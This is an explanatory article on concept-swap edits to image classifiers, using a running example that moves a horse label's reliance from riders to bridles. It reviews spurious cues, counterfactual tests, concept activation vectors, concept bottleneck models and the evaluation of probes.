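# Swapping one concept for another in an image classifier's decision rule

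## What a concept swap is and why someone would make one

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and gives it labels from a fixed list, such as horse, bicycle or sofa. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until it labels a large set of example photographs correctly, without anyone specifying what a horse looks like. The resulting classifier can work well and still rely on something its owners don't want it to use. For example, the horse label may depend partly on the presence of a rider, so that a horse without one goes unlabelled.

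A concept swap is an edit to a trained network that stops one thing in the picture from counting towards a label and makes another thing, chosen by a person, count instead. In the horse case, the editor might replace the rider with the bridle, the leather headgear that carries the reins, as evidence for the label. "Concept" is used loosely here. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, take it to mean a notion that someone can describe in ordinary language and, in an image, a meaningful region.

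The rider and the bridle are an illustration. Nobody appears to have published that exact edit, but similar ones have been published. In *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks*, He, Shen and colleagues (2024) worked on a classifier of ships, tanks and aircraft that recognised one type of aircraft carrier partly by a patch of background. They replaced the patch in the decision rule with the ship's island, the tower on its deck. Accuracy on that carrier rose from 69% to 74%, or three or four more correct answers on 70 test photographs, but they had also changed other things in the same round.

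### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a photograph of a woman riding a bay horse as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A 224 by 224 pixel image, a common size, has about 150,000 numbers. The network passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. Numbers in the early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, while those in later layers tend to respond to larger things such as legs, faces or straps. The numbers a layer computes from an image are called features.

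Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, write the whole process as f(x) = h(g(x)). The function g turns the image x into features, and h, the classification head, turns the features into a class score, or logit, for each label. This score is a raw number, not yet a probability. In many networks the head computes each score as a weighted sum, multiplying each feature by a fixed weight and adding up the results plus a constant. A classifier that must choose a single label takes the one with the highest score. A classifier that may give several labels, or none, compares each score with a threshold and labels the photograph "horse" if the horse score is above it.

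No single feature has to stand for the rider. Researchers usually look instead for a direction in the features, called a concept vector, which they get by training a simple linear classifier to tell images that contain the concept from images that don't; Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, review the many variants. Suppose such directions exist for three concepts, and that each concept has a strength between 0 and 1 in any photograph. With invented weights, the horse score might then look like this:

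horse score = 2 × horse's body + 3 × rider + 0 × bridle

Suppose the threshold is 3.5. With the woman riding it, the bay scores 5 and is labeled a horse. When she dismounts, the same horse scores 2 and gets no label. A concept whose presence changes a class score in this way is a cue for the class, and the dependence itself ("a rider raises the horse score") is a prediction rule. The rider is a cue in this formula. The bridle is visible in the photograph but isn't a cue, because it has no effect on the score.

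### How a rider becomes a cue

Training shows the network a labelled photograph, measures how far its scores are from what the label requires, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If riders appear in most of the training photographs of horses but in few of those of sofas and aeroplanes, giving the rider more weight reduces the error, so training increases that weight. Nothing in this procedure distinguishes a part of the horse from something sitting on it. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) points out, about a similar case, that a model cannot determine whether a feature that discriminates well in training will be unwelcome later.

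There is evidence that this happens with horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) examined a classifier on the horse images of PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs, and grouped its decisions by which parts of each image had mattered. This revealed four strategies. One relied on a horse together with a rider, and another on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two relied on a source tag that photographers had left on their pictures, one in portrait format and one in landscape. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and the classifier failed when researchers removed it. The evidence about riders is weaker, because it shows that the rider region contributed to some decisions but not that those horses would have lost their label without the rider.

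The "Clever Hans" of the title was a horse, famous around 1900, that seemed to do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts how Hans read the questioner's face and could not answer when the face was out of sight. The classifiers named after him are hard to catch because, as *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains, the test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs and carry the same tags. Test accuracy therefore stays high until someone uses the system on other pictures. Newer designs have not eliminated this reliance on incidental cues. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) found two kinds of classifier still relying on the background, water or land, to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

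A tag, a stretch of water and a rider are all spurious cues, meaning that they appear with the class in the training images but are not part of what makes something a member of it. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) counts a concept as spurious if it is not a physical or anatomical attribute of the object and may correlate with the label through dataset bias without being causally related to what the object is.

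By that test the bridle is spurious too, because a horse without a bridle is still a horse. The swap therefore replaces one spurious cue with another. The case for it has to be practical, because horses wear bridles when people lead, hold or tie them up as well as when people ride them, and bicycles don't have bridles. Someone who wanted a classifier to recognise horses by what makes them horses would shift the weight to the head, legs and mane.

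### Two different edits called "replacing the rider with the bridle"

The phrase "replace the rider with the bridle" can describe two operations on the network, and they have different effects.

A remapping edit changes a layer so that one concept produces the output that another used to produce. Such an edit could make a bridle produce the same output as a rider, so that every later layer treats the bridle as a rider. The best-known example comes from *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), which changed a classifier so that it processed snow as it had processed asphalt road. The edit needed a single exemplar, a pair of original and altered images showing which concept to treat as which.

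A reweighting edit changes how much each concept counts towards a class score without changing the layers. In the formula above, the editor would set the rider's weight to 0 and the bridle's to 3. Lee and colleagues describe such an edit for a classifier that had learned to predict "table" partly from the presence of a dog. The editor removes the dog's contribution to the table score but keeps its contribution to the scores of other classes.

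Reweighting changes only the horse score, but a remapped layer feeds into the score for every class. If the "bicycle" score also uses the rider signal, a bridle in a photograph will now raise that score too.

Remapping also leaves the old cue in place. The 2021 edit taught the classifier to treat snow as road, while road still counted as road. This suited the edit's purpose, because a car on a snowy street should get the same label as a car on a clear one. In the horse example, the rider is the cue to remove, and making bridles count like riders doesn't stop riders from counting. A full swap must both remove the old cue and install the new one. The table works through this for four photographs, using the invented weights and the threshold of 3.5. It assumes that the ridden camel's body gives half as strong a signal as a horse's body, and that the rider and bridle signals add together after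 remapping.

| Photograph | Before any edit | Bridle remapped to rider | Rider's weight removed | Full swap by reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridden horse with bridle | 5, horse | 8, horse | 2, no label | 5, horse |
| Led horse with bridle, no rider | 2, no label | 5, horse | 2, no label | 5, horse |
| Loose horse, no bridle or rider | 2, no label | 2, no label | 2, no label | 2, no label |
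| Ridden camel, no bridle | 4, horse | 4, horse | 1, no label | 1, no label |

Remapping alone labels the led horse correctly but still labels the camel a horse. Removal alone corrects the camel but misses every horse, because the threshold was set for scores that included the rider's 3 points. The numbers here are invented, but *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* reports much the same result for concept bottleneck models, which score named concepts and then compute class scores from those concept scores alone. When the researchers only deleted the weights on background concepts, accuracy on landbirds photographed over water rose by 40 percentage points. Accuracy on waterbirds fell by 53 points over water and by 23 over land, the pattern to expect if the model now called most birds landbirds. When they retrained the weights on bird concepts alone, the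 classifier stayed accurate when the backgrounds changed. Xiong and colleagues also warn that deleting a harmful concept may not fix the errors, and offer a method that searches a wider list of concepts for a replacement.

One half of the swap can also undo the other. Suppose an editor first remaps the bridle to the rider and then sets the rider's weight in the horse score to zero. This also removes the bridle's influence, because its signal now reaches the head as a rider signal. An editor who installs the bridle by remapping has to remove the rider earlier in the network, before the two signals merge.

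The loose horse stays unlabelled in every column. It has neither a rider nor a bridle, so moving weight from one to the other cannot raise its score.

### Correcting one photograph, retraining, or editing

The narrowest way to fix a missed horse is to correct that one prediction. In a concept bottleneck model, a person can override a concept score by hand, which changes the label for that photograph. The network stays the same and will miss the next riderless horse in the same way. Xiong and colleagues complain that most existing methods either explain the error or fix it for a single sample. A concept swap changes the rule for all images, including those the old rule happened to get right.

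The obvious remedy is to gather photographs of horses without riders and train again. This does not require knowing where in the network the rider is represented, and with enough varied photographs the rider becomes a less useful predictor, so training is less likely to preserve the network's reliance on it. However, *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) notes that this type of misbehaviour often first appears at the user's end, where retraining may not be practical. *A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks* adds that new labelled data are costly and not guaranteed to bring the desired improvement. Its own method still requires training. People revise a small diagram of the concepts behind a class, which takes about a minute per class, and the network is then trained for 100 passes through the data to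 follow the revised diagram. The method mainly saves the work of collecting and labelling data.

Fine-tuning, which trains the finished network further on a modest set of new examples, lies between the two. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) compared fine-tuning with its editing method on the same data and found that fine-tuning often caused more errors than it fixed. The comparison is fair for someone who has one example, but it is weak evidence of how fine-tuning would perform with ten thousand.

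David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, tells a story in his talks that supports a more general argument for editing. His group wanted pictures of bedrooms with the lamps switched off, but could not get them from image generators that work from a written prompt, perhaps because captions seldom mention that a lamp is off. In one informal trial with the generator DALL-E 2, three prompts produced one borderline success, in which the whole room was dark. The group did better with a generator that was trained on bedrooms and took no prompt. They found a unit inside it that controlled the brightness of the lamps, and turned it down. But lamplight reflected from the walls remained, because about twenty other units controlled subtler lighting effects, and two lamps in the same room could only be dimmed together.

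Fine-tuning is limited by how well people can judge a model's outputs, while editing is limited by how well they understand its internals. If human raters reward economics papers for being persuasive as well as true, fine-tuning on their ratings will raise both qualities, but an editor who could distinguish the two inside the model might raise truth alone. An edit might also need few examples or none, and if the account behind it is right, it should work on inputs unlike any the editor looked at. This argument is conjecture, and there is no sign that anyone fine-tuned the bedroom generator to see whether that would have worked just as well.

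The conjecture is less convincing for horses than for economics papers, since anyone can judge whether a photograph shows a horse. Editing is still appealing when photographs of riderless horses are scarce, or when the classifier will be used on scenes that nobody thought to collect. But it requires more understanding of the network than the swap's simple description suggests. Nearly every ridden horse wears a bridle, so the network may not learn to represent rider and bridle separately from the training photographs. If its features only blend the two, an editor has no separate bridle feature to move the weight to.

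## Finding the existing rule and stating the change

Anyone replacing the rider must first show that the horse label depends on it, which the study of the PASCAL VOC photographs did not do. A counterfactual test can determine whether the label depends on a concept by changing only that concept's pixels and comparing the classifier's outputs before and after.

### Altering one concept and counting the errors

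*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* describes an automated version of this test. The researchers ran it in 2021 on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to a type of object, marked where a concept such as grass appeared. A second program repainted the marked pixels in another texture, such as snow, gravel or graffiti. The researchers measured how much accuracy fell on photographs containing the concept, averaged over the textures.

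For VGG16, an older network design, altering the grass lowered accuracy on "croquet ball" by 25% and left accuracy on "collie" unchanged. The classifier also relied on people to recognise a tench, a fish that anglers often hold up in photographs, on dresses to recognise a groom, and on the road to recognise a race car. The tench example is the most similar to the horse and its rider. ImageNet's test set has only about 50 photographs per class, so a 25% drop is at most a dozen photographs.

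Two networks can learn different rules from the same photographs, so an editor has to test the particular network they mean to edit. When the researchers altered the trees around three-toed sloths, a ResNet-50 lost more than 30% of its accuracy on that class, while a VGG16 lost less than 5%.

For the horse classifier, the test would repaint the riders in photographs of ridden horses and count how many photographs lose the label "horse". But repainting doesn't remove a rider's outline, so a classifier that recognises riders by shape might keep every label. The new texture can also lower accuracy by itself. Graffiti and autumn colours hurt the ImageNet classifiers more than wood or metal did, and giving plants a floral texture reduced accuracy on "damselfly" by 15% more than making them snowy did. The editor could get a baseline by repainting a patch of background of similar size in the same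 photographs.

Accuracy can also miss a cue that affects the score without changing the label. In the invented formula, the rider adds 3 points and the threshold is 3.5. If a horse's body contributed 4 points, removing the rider would lower the score from 7 to 4, and the label would stay the same even though the rider had supplied almost half the score. Recording the class scores as well as the labels helps reveal such a cue.

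The bridle needs the same test, because the swap depends on the bridle not already affecting the classifier's decision. This is harder to check because the 2021 procedure treated a concept as present only if it covered at least 100 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. A rider easily covers that much, but the thin straps of a bridle may not when the horse is photographed from across a field.

### Searching for cues nobody suspected

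A counterfactual test can only check a suspicion someone already has, and only for concepts the segmentation model can mark. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) describes a search that starts from the network instead. It works on vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process them together.

They first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the transformer's computation. It does so with thousands of features, of which only a few are active at a time. This restriction pushes each feature towards standing for one recognisable thing, such as a wheel or a patch of blue. Every feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to later layers. The influence of feature s on a later feature t is the dot product of the two:

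influence of s on t = (sum of the decoder vectors of s for the layers between them) · (encoder vector of t)

This calculation uses no photographs, and it can give a large result for two features that rarely occur together, so the researchers multiply the result by how often both are active in real images. To check the result, they set the ten most influential concepts for each of 50 random ImageNet classes to their average values. This lowered the accuracy of a transformer trained on ImageNet from 70% to 44%, while doing the same to randomly chosen concepts lowered it only to 66%.

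To find spurious cues for a class, they pick the feature that most affects the class score, then measure how much each of the other features influences it and how often the two are active together in photographs of the class. They call a concept with high influence spurious if it rarely occurs with the class and causal if it often does. A concept that occurs often but has little influence is "non-discriminative". The search turned up graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", the only two classes they present. Both results agree with earlier findings by other researchers. No one has to label images for the search, but a person still has to look at the pictures that activate a feature to see that it stands for graffiti.

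This search would probably misclassify the rider as a causal concept. A cue can be rare in a class and still be good evidence for it. If most of the graffiti in the training photographs is on freight cars, training will give graffiti weight even though most freight cars have none. Riders, however, are common in photographs of horses, so a rider feature with high influence would also have high co-occurrence, and the search would list it among the causal concepts with the horse's head. The researchers pool photographs from three collections to reduce the bias of any one of them, but pooling doesn't help if photographers everywhere prefer ridden horses. An editor looking for a cue like the rider should therefore read the causal list too, and run a counterfactual test on anything suspicious. Chen and colleagues caution that their graphs do not fully capture causal relations.

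### Four ways to write down the swap

Once the editor knows that the classifier relies on the rider, they have to state which cue it should use instead. A complete statement specifies which classes change, how strongly the new cue should affect the decision, and what should happen to the old cue. Editing methods accept instructions in different forms, most of which leave some of these details unspecified.

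The editor can state the change with **an exemplar and a mask**, by supplying two versions of a photograph and marking the region where they differ. This requires an example of how the concept looks, but not a name for it. For the snow edit of 2021, researchers marked the road in a photograph of a police van and covered it with snow. The edit then made the network process the marked region of the altered picture as it had processed the same region of the original.

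The method compares two versions of an image location by location, so it suits road and snow, which occupy the same pixels, but not rider and bridle. Suppose the editor takes a photograph of a ridden horse, paints out the rider, adds a bridle to the head and marks both places. The method would match the bridle with a bare head, and the empty sky above the horse's back with the rider. The network would then learn to treat sky as a rider. To match the bridle with the rider, someone would have to pair the two places by hand, which is not part of the published method.

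Removing the rider is easier to express. The same researchers stopped a classifier from being misled by the written word "iPod" by pairing a photograph of the word with one in which a white patch covered it. For the horse rule, an editor would pair a ridden horse with the same image with the rider painted out. This pair doesn't specify a class, so the edit would also make the network ignore riders when it looks for bicycles. The pair also doesn't specify how strong the change should be, since the method tries to make the two regions equivalent. If the rider is a woman in a red jacket, one pair doesn't show whether the editor means riders, people or red jackets.

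The editor can name the concepts in words, by typing "rider" and "bridle". Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP converts text and images into vectors in the same space, so its vector for the word "stripes" can serve as the concept vector for stripes. They find candidate words by looking up each class in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, which records, for instance, that a cat has whiskers and sharp claws.

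Naming a concept helps other people understand what the editor means, but it doesn't guarantee that the vector matches. The vector for "rider" may also cover cyclists, for example. CLIP is also less reliable for specialised terms, such as the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists look for in moles, than for common ones like "stripes", and "bridle" may fall somewhere in between. Even with perfect vectors, the instruction "replace rider with bridle" doesn't specify what should happen to other classes or how strong the edit should be, and "replace" can mean either a remapping or a reweighting edit.

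**An entry in a table of classes and concepts.** Yuksekgonul and colleagues turn a trained network into a concept bottleneck model, whose last step is a table of weights with one number for each class and concept. The editor changes the numbers. With invented weights, the swap looks like this:

| Class | Horse's body | Rider | Bridle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, before | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Horse, after | 2 | 0 | 3 |
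| Bicycle, before and after | 0 | 2 | 0 |

This is the most complete of the four forms. It limits the change to one class, sets a strength and removes the old cue, while riders still count towards "bicycle". *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* also uses named concepts, but less precisely. The person either keeps a concept or removes it for the whole task, so riders would no longer count towards "bicycle" either.

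Moving the weight of 3 from rider to bridle transfers the same effect only if both concept scores vary over the same range. If the rider score typically rises by 0.5 when a rider appears, but the bridle score rises by only 0.1 when a bridle appears, bridle needs a weight of 15 to have the same effect. Other columns, such as "saddle" or "person", may still carry information about the rider after the rider weight is set to zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that the weights may not reflect a concept's causal effect, so the editor should repeat the counterfactual test after the edit.

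**A node in a graph of visual concepts.** A graph for the class "horse" might show a head, legs and a rider as nodes, with links showing how they relate. The editor deletes the rider and attaches a bridle to the head. He and colleagues used this form when they replaced the patch of background with the ship's island. The graph confines the change to one class and marks the old cue for removal. Unlike a table of weights, it can also specify that the bridle should be on a head and not on a hook in the stable. But the graph only describes the network, so deleting a node changes nothing in the network until further training brings it into line with the graph. That training also determines how strongly the bridle will count.

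The concept circuits of Chen, Li and Peng are graphs too, but their nodes are features that the transcoder has extracted from the network. An editor could find and suppress a rider node, but could not add a bridle node if the network had never learned to represent bridles.

### Whether the bridle is a good choice

The definition that rules out the bridle as a spurious concept comes from the debugging study's instructions to an automated rater, the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. The bridle is spurious because it is not a physical or anatomical attribute of the horse, while a mane or the shape of the head would be acceptable. The six human raters, all graduate students in computer science, had looser instructions. They were asked to mark concepts shown as image patches if the patches did not focus on the correct object, and concepts given as words if they seemed irrelevant or non-causal.

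A rater might judge a bridle differently under each instruction. They might well keep a patch that shows a bridle, because it also shows the head underneath, but strike out the word "bridle". The study didn't include bridles, but its raters agreed far more about patches than about words. Pairs of raters who judged the same model agreed on 97.9% of patches in a task about birds and 82.4% in a task about cats and dogs. For words, the figures were 51.4% and 44.8%. The patches and words came from different models with different sets of concepts, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Even so, two editors might draw the line between horse and equipment in different places.

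Passing the criterion doesn't make a concept a useful cue either. Zebras have manes and donkeys have heads shaped much like a horse's, so a classifier that had to tell horses from these animals would need other cues as well. Conversely, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* acknowledges that an expert may want to keep a spurious concept they know works well in practice. That is the only argument for keeping the bridle, and whether it holds depends on where the classifier will be used. It is reasonable in a riding school, where staff lead bridled horses about all day, but not for a herd at pasture.

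### How well people choose

There is some evidence that people can spot a bad cue quickly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked 30 volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, to edit classifiers in nine scenarios. In each scenario, one class appeared with a misleading cue in the training photographs. For example, every keyboard appeared with a cat, but the test photographs showed keyboards without cats. The volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for that class and ticked the ones to delete. Nobody told them what the cue was, and they learned how accurate the models were only after finishing all nine scenarios.

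The volunteers deleted 3.65 concepts per scenario on average and took 34 seconds to do it. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, so the gain came from the volunteers' choice of concepts. Fine-tuning on photographs like those in the test reached 82.4%, but an editor may not have such photographs. The benefit varied widely. Accuracy rose from 52% to 79% for keyboards, but only from 42% to 46% for televisions, which had appeared with fireplaces in training.

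The volunteers in this study removed cues, which is half of a swap. None of them had to propose a new cue or decide how much it should count.

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) let people write new rules, but for tables of data rather than images. Its 43 participants worked with datasets on income, house prices and heart disease, each with four or five attributes such as age or cholesterol. The researchers displayed small neural networks as decision trees. One group could only read the tree, a second could rewrite it, and a third could rewrite it and ask the software to improve the result. The researchers had deliberately trained each network on data that conflicted with the guidelines they gave the participants.

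On data that fitted the guidelines, the networks were right 49.5% of the time in the read-only group, 71.4% after people edited them by hand and 75.7% after people edited them with help. On the data the networks had originally learned from, the figures were 78.9% for read-only, 59.8% for editing by hand and 69.9% for editing with help. Some loss there was to be expected, since the participants were steering the networks towards different rules, but it shows that an edit that makes sense to a person can reduce accuracy on cases the old rule handled well. The researchers say that their method does not extend directly to vision, where people recognise things without deliberate reasoning.

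In a preliminary study of how people edit such rules, the 14 participants had firm views on which attributes should matter but often asked for help with the numbers, such as the age or blood pressure at which a rule should apply. Someone editing the horse rule would probably have the same difficulty. With the invented weights, a led horse gets 2 points for its body and needs more than 3.5, so the bridle must be worth more than 1.5. If it is worth more than 3.5, the classifier will label a bridle hanging on a stable wall as a horse. The editor can name the bridle in a few seconds but needs photographs of led horses and of empty stables to find that range.

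## Matching a human concept to the network's features

An editor who has chosen the bridle still has to find its concept vector, the direction in a layer's features that represents it. Using a single direction assumes that a bridle changes the features in much the same way in every photograph. More complicated shapes, such as curved regions, can capture concepts that don't fit this assumption, but Lee and colleagues point out that these shapes are harder to interpret.

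### Directions from example images

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, gave the best-known recipe. To find a vector for bridles, an analyst collects pictures that show bridles and a second set of random pictures, and records the features that one layer computes from each. They then train a linear classifier, called a probe, on the two sets of features:

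bridle score = v · g(x) + b

As before, g(x) is the list of features for image x. The list v contains one weight per feature, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Training adjusts v and b until the score is positive for pictures with bridles and negative for the others. The weights v, treated as a direction, are the concept activation vector. Moving the features along v raises the bridle score more than moving them the same distance in any other direction.

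The method needs few pictures and does not change the network. Kim and colleagues represented a concept with as few as 30 images from a search engine. They then measured how much a concept matters to a class. For "striped" and "zebra", they calculated whether a tiny step along the "striped" vector would raise each zebra photograph's zebra score, and reported the share of photographs for which it would.

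A probe usually goes wrong because it gives weight to anything that helps it tell the two sets apart. If the pictures with bridles also show riders and the random pictures don't, the probe gives weight to riders too. Even a randomly chosen set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its measured effect on the class is consistent. This check filters out meaningless vectors, but it wouldn't filter out a rider vector labelled "bridle", because riders also have a consistent effect on the horse score.

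A simpler recipe uses the same pictures and trains nothing. The analyst averages the features of each set and subtracts:

v = (mean of g(x) over images with the concept) − (mean of g(x) over images without it)

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found that this method works well with few pictures but hardly improves with more, which they attribute to the averaging. If 99 of 100 bridle photographs include a rider, the mean contains nearly the full effect of a rider, even though the hundredth shows that a bridle can appear without one. A probe can instead adjust its weights to fit that one photograph.

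The difference of means estimates what a bridle adds to the features, which is what an editor needs to know to make the network behave as if a bridle were present. The probe's weights are good for detecting a bridle, but they can leave out features that bridles share with other things. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, prefer the difference of means because a probe can pick up noise and unrelated features when it maximises the separation.

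### Directions from masks and from words

Both recipes treat the photograph as a whole, so anything in it can end up in the vector. A mask, which marks the pixels that show the concept, narrows this down. In a convolutional network, the layers keep a coarse map of the image, a grid of cells with a list of features for each. The analyst can shrink the mask to the size of the grid and average the features on either side of its outline:

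v = (mean features of cells inside the mask) − (mean features of cells outside it)

Published methods more often train a probe on the cells. Lee and colleagues trace this approach to Net2Vec, a 2018 method, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use a version of it. They adjust v until the weighted sum of the features is high in the cells the mask marks and low in the rest.

Training a vector with masks requires an outline for every example picture, drawn by a person or a segmentation model, and tends to favour textures over the features that distinguish a concept. For the concept "car", the mask-trained vector responded to shiny metal, while the ordinary probe responded to wheels and road. A bridle's thin straps are also hard to isolate. In the last stage of a ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, each cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, so a strap a few pixels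 wide shares its cell with the horse's cheek. Earlier layers have also mixed in information from the surrounding area, so a rider just above the horse's head can affect the features of that cell.

An editor with no pictures of bridles can start from the word. In 2023 Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Text2Concept*, extended CLIP's ability to compare text with images to classifiers that had never been trained on text. They passed the ImageNet training photographs through both the classifier and CLIP, and trained a linear map to predict CLIP's features from the classifier's:

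A g(x) + c ≈ CLIP's features for x

A is a grid of learned weights and c is a list of constants. To look for a concept, the researchers put its name into stock phrases such as "a photo of a bridle", averaged CLIP's vectors for the phrases, and compared the average, t, with the mapped features of an image. Ignoring scaling and constants, the comparison is t · A g(x), which equals (Aᵀt) · g(x), where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. Aᵀt is therefore a direction in the classifier's own features for detecting the concept, like a probe's weights. The researchers also considered mapping CLIP's text vectors into the classifier's features, which would produce a concept vector directly, but found that this worked less well.

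In a test on a ResNet50 and a dataset with labels for 28 attributes, a picture with an attribute scored higher than a picture without it about 80% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. That is good for a method that uses no labelled examples of the attributes, but 28% of the attributes fell below 75%. The method can fail because CLIP's vector for "bridle" may include whatever tends to accompany bridles in captioned photographs, or because the linear map can't recover a distinction that the classifier's features don't contain. The editor therefore still needs pictures to check the vector, even though building it doesn't require collecting any.

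### Fixing the direction before training

All of these methods search a finished network. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, instead choose a direction for the concept in advance and train the network to use it. They scale each example's features to length 1 and add two terms to the quantity that training minimises:

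total loss = task loss + λ₁ × crowding + λ₂ × (1 − z · v)

Here z is the scaled list of features, v is the chosen direction, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each term. The crowding term penalises pairs of examples whose features point in almost the same direction. The last term applies only to examples labelled for the concept, and it is zero when their features point exactly along v.

Researchers tried matching the concept "red" to a single feature in a very small network that compresses a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstructs it. They assigned red to the first number, using about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 (0.09%). After training, they deleted that number's contribution each time the network ran. The reconstruction error for pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 that a plain grey output would give, while lime, cyan and purple came out as before.

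Permanent deletion was harder. Setting the weights into and out of the first number to zero raised the error by 0.33 for red but also by 0.34 for cyan, because nothing had kept the network from using that number for other colours too. A revised version added terms that pushed all colours away from the red axis early in training, before drawing red back to it. Permanent deletion then raised the error for red by 0.34 and left cyan unaffected. These figures come from the most selective of the best models in 60 training runs, and the selectivity of permanent deletion varied considerably between runs.

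Colours are an easy case because their labels are unambiguous and the training data contained every combination of red, green and blue. But if nearly every labelled bridle photograph shows a rider, the anchoring term will also pull riders towards the bridle axis. The method also requires training the network from the start, which most people who want a swap are trying to avoid. Fraser and Wielopolski leave open how to apply it to transformers.

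### Why high accuracy doesn't identify the concept

Researchers commonly judge a concept vector by how accurately its probe recognises the concept in new pictures. *Probing the Probes* shows that a probe can do well on this test without any examples of the concept. Its experiments cover 148 kinds of object, including horses, cars and buildings, and use a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet.

For each object, the researchers first trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They ran this probe on more pictures without the object and collected 50 that it misclassified as containing it. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these 50 pictures from the original 50 without the object. For "horse", the second probe's training set contained no horses, so the probe could learn only features that tend to occur with horses.

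On new pictures, half of which contained the object, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the deliberately wrong ones 74%. The two vectors for each object also pointed in similar directions. The usual measure of this similarity is the cosine, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average cosine between the ordinary and deliberately wrong vectors was 0.62. By comparison, the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in the same room, had a cosine of 0.44.

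An accuracy of around 80% therefore can't show that a vector represents horses rather than their usual surroundings. The experiment is less conclusive about how much of an ordinary vector represents surroundings, because the ordinary probe was trained on pictures of the object and its mistakes partly reflect what it learned about that object. For example, the pictures it mistook for dogs included other animals, which have some parts in common with dogs. Some of the overlap between the two dog vectors may come from those parts.

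This happens so easily partly because the layer computes about 100,000 numbers from each image, while each probe has only 100 training pictures. All 148 probes separated their training pictures perfectly, but a vast number of other directions would have done so too.

The researchers propose three measures to use alongside accuracy, including hard accuracy and the segmentation score. Hard accuracy is accuracy on pictures whose backgrounds have been replaced with random ones. The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for a concept that comes from inside its mask. The table gives both for vectors trained on 50 pictures with each object and 50 without it. A vector with "shared weights" uses the same weights in every cell of the grid, so it responds to a horse in the same way anywhere in the picture.

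| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Evidence inside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Mask-trained | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Probe, shared weights | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference of means, shared weights | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Mask-trained, shared weights | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

On random backgrounds, the ordinary probe is barely better than guessing. Some of the drop may occur because pasting an object onto a strange background confuses the network, rather than because the probe relies on the background. But the mask-trained vectors did better on the same pasted pictures, despite doing much worse on ordinary ones. Choosing vectors by their ordinary accuracy would therefore reject the ones that depend least on the background. Still, the best hard accuracy is only about 61%, and the researchers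 conclude that none of their vectors fully matched its concept.

The third measure, augmentation robustness, starts from a change that should leave the concept alone, such as flipping the picture or removing its colour, and checks how much of the resulting change in the features lies along v:

robustness = 1 − average of |v · Δ| / ‖Δ‖

Δ is the change in the features, ‖Δ‖ is its length, and v has length 1. All the methods scored above 0.9, but a high score doesn't confirm that a vector is good. With 100,000 features, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so a random vector would also score close to 1. A low score can still reveal a bad vector.

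Looking at what a vector responds to can reveal mistakes that don't show up in the scores. The researchers mapped which parts of a picture raised each concept's score. Vectors for "building" often responded to the upper corners, perhaps because visible sky suggests an outdoor scene. Images generated to match the ordinary probe's "horse" vector contained more grass or hay than those generated to match the mask-trained one. For cars, subtracting the wrong vector from the right one made roads and vegetation much less prominent in the generated images, though the researchers judged the improvement only by eye.

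Accuracy is also a poor guide to which layer to use. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) obtained vectors for "striped" from several layers of a ResNet50, all more than 96% accurate. The vector from a late layer had a positive effect on the scores for "tiger" and "leopard", but stripes appeared to make no difference when tested with vectors from earlier layers. The researchers think that each layer represents a different aspect of the concept. Anyone editing the network therefore needs a vector from the layer they will change, and has to check it there.

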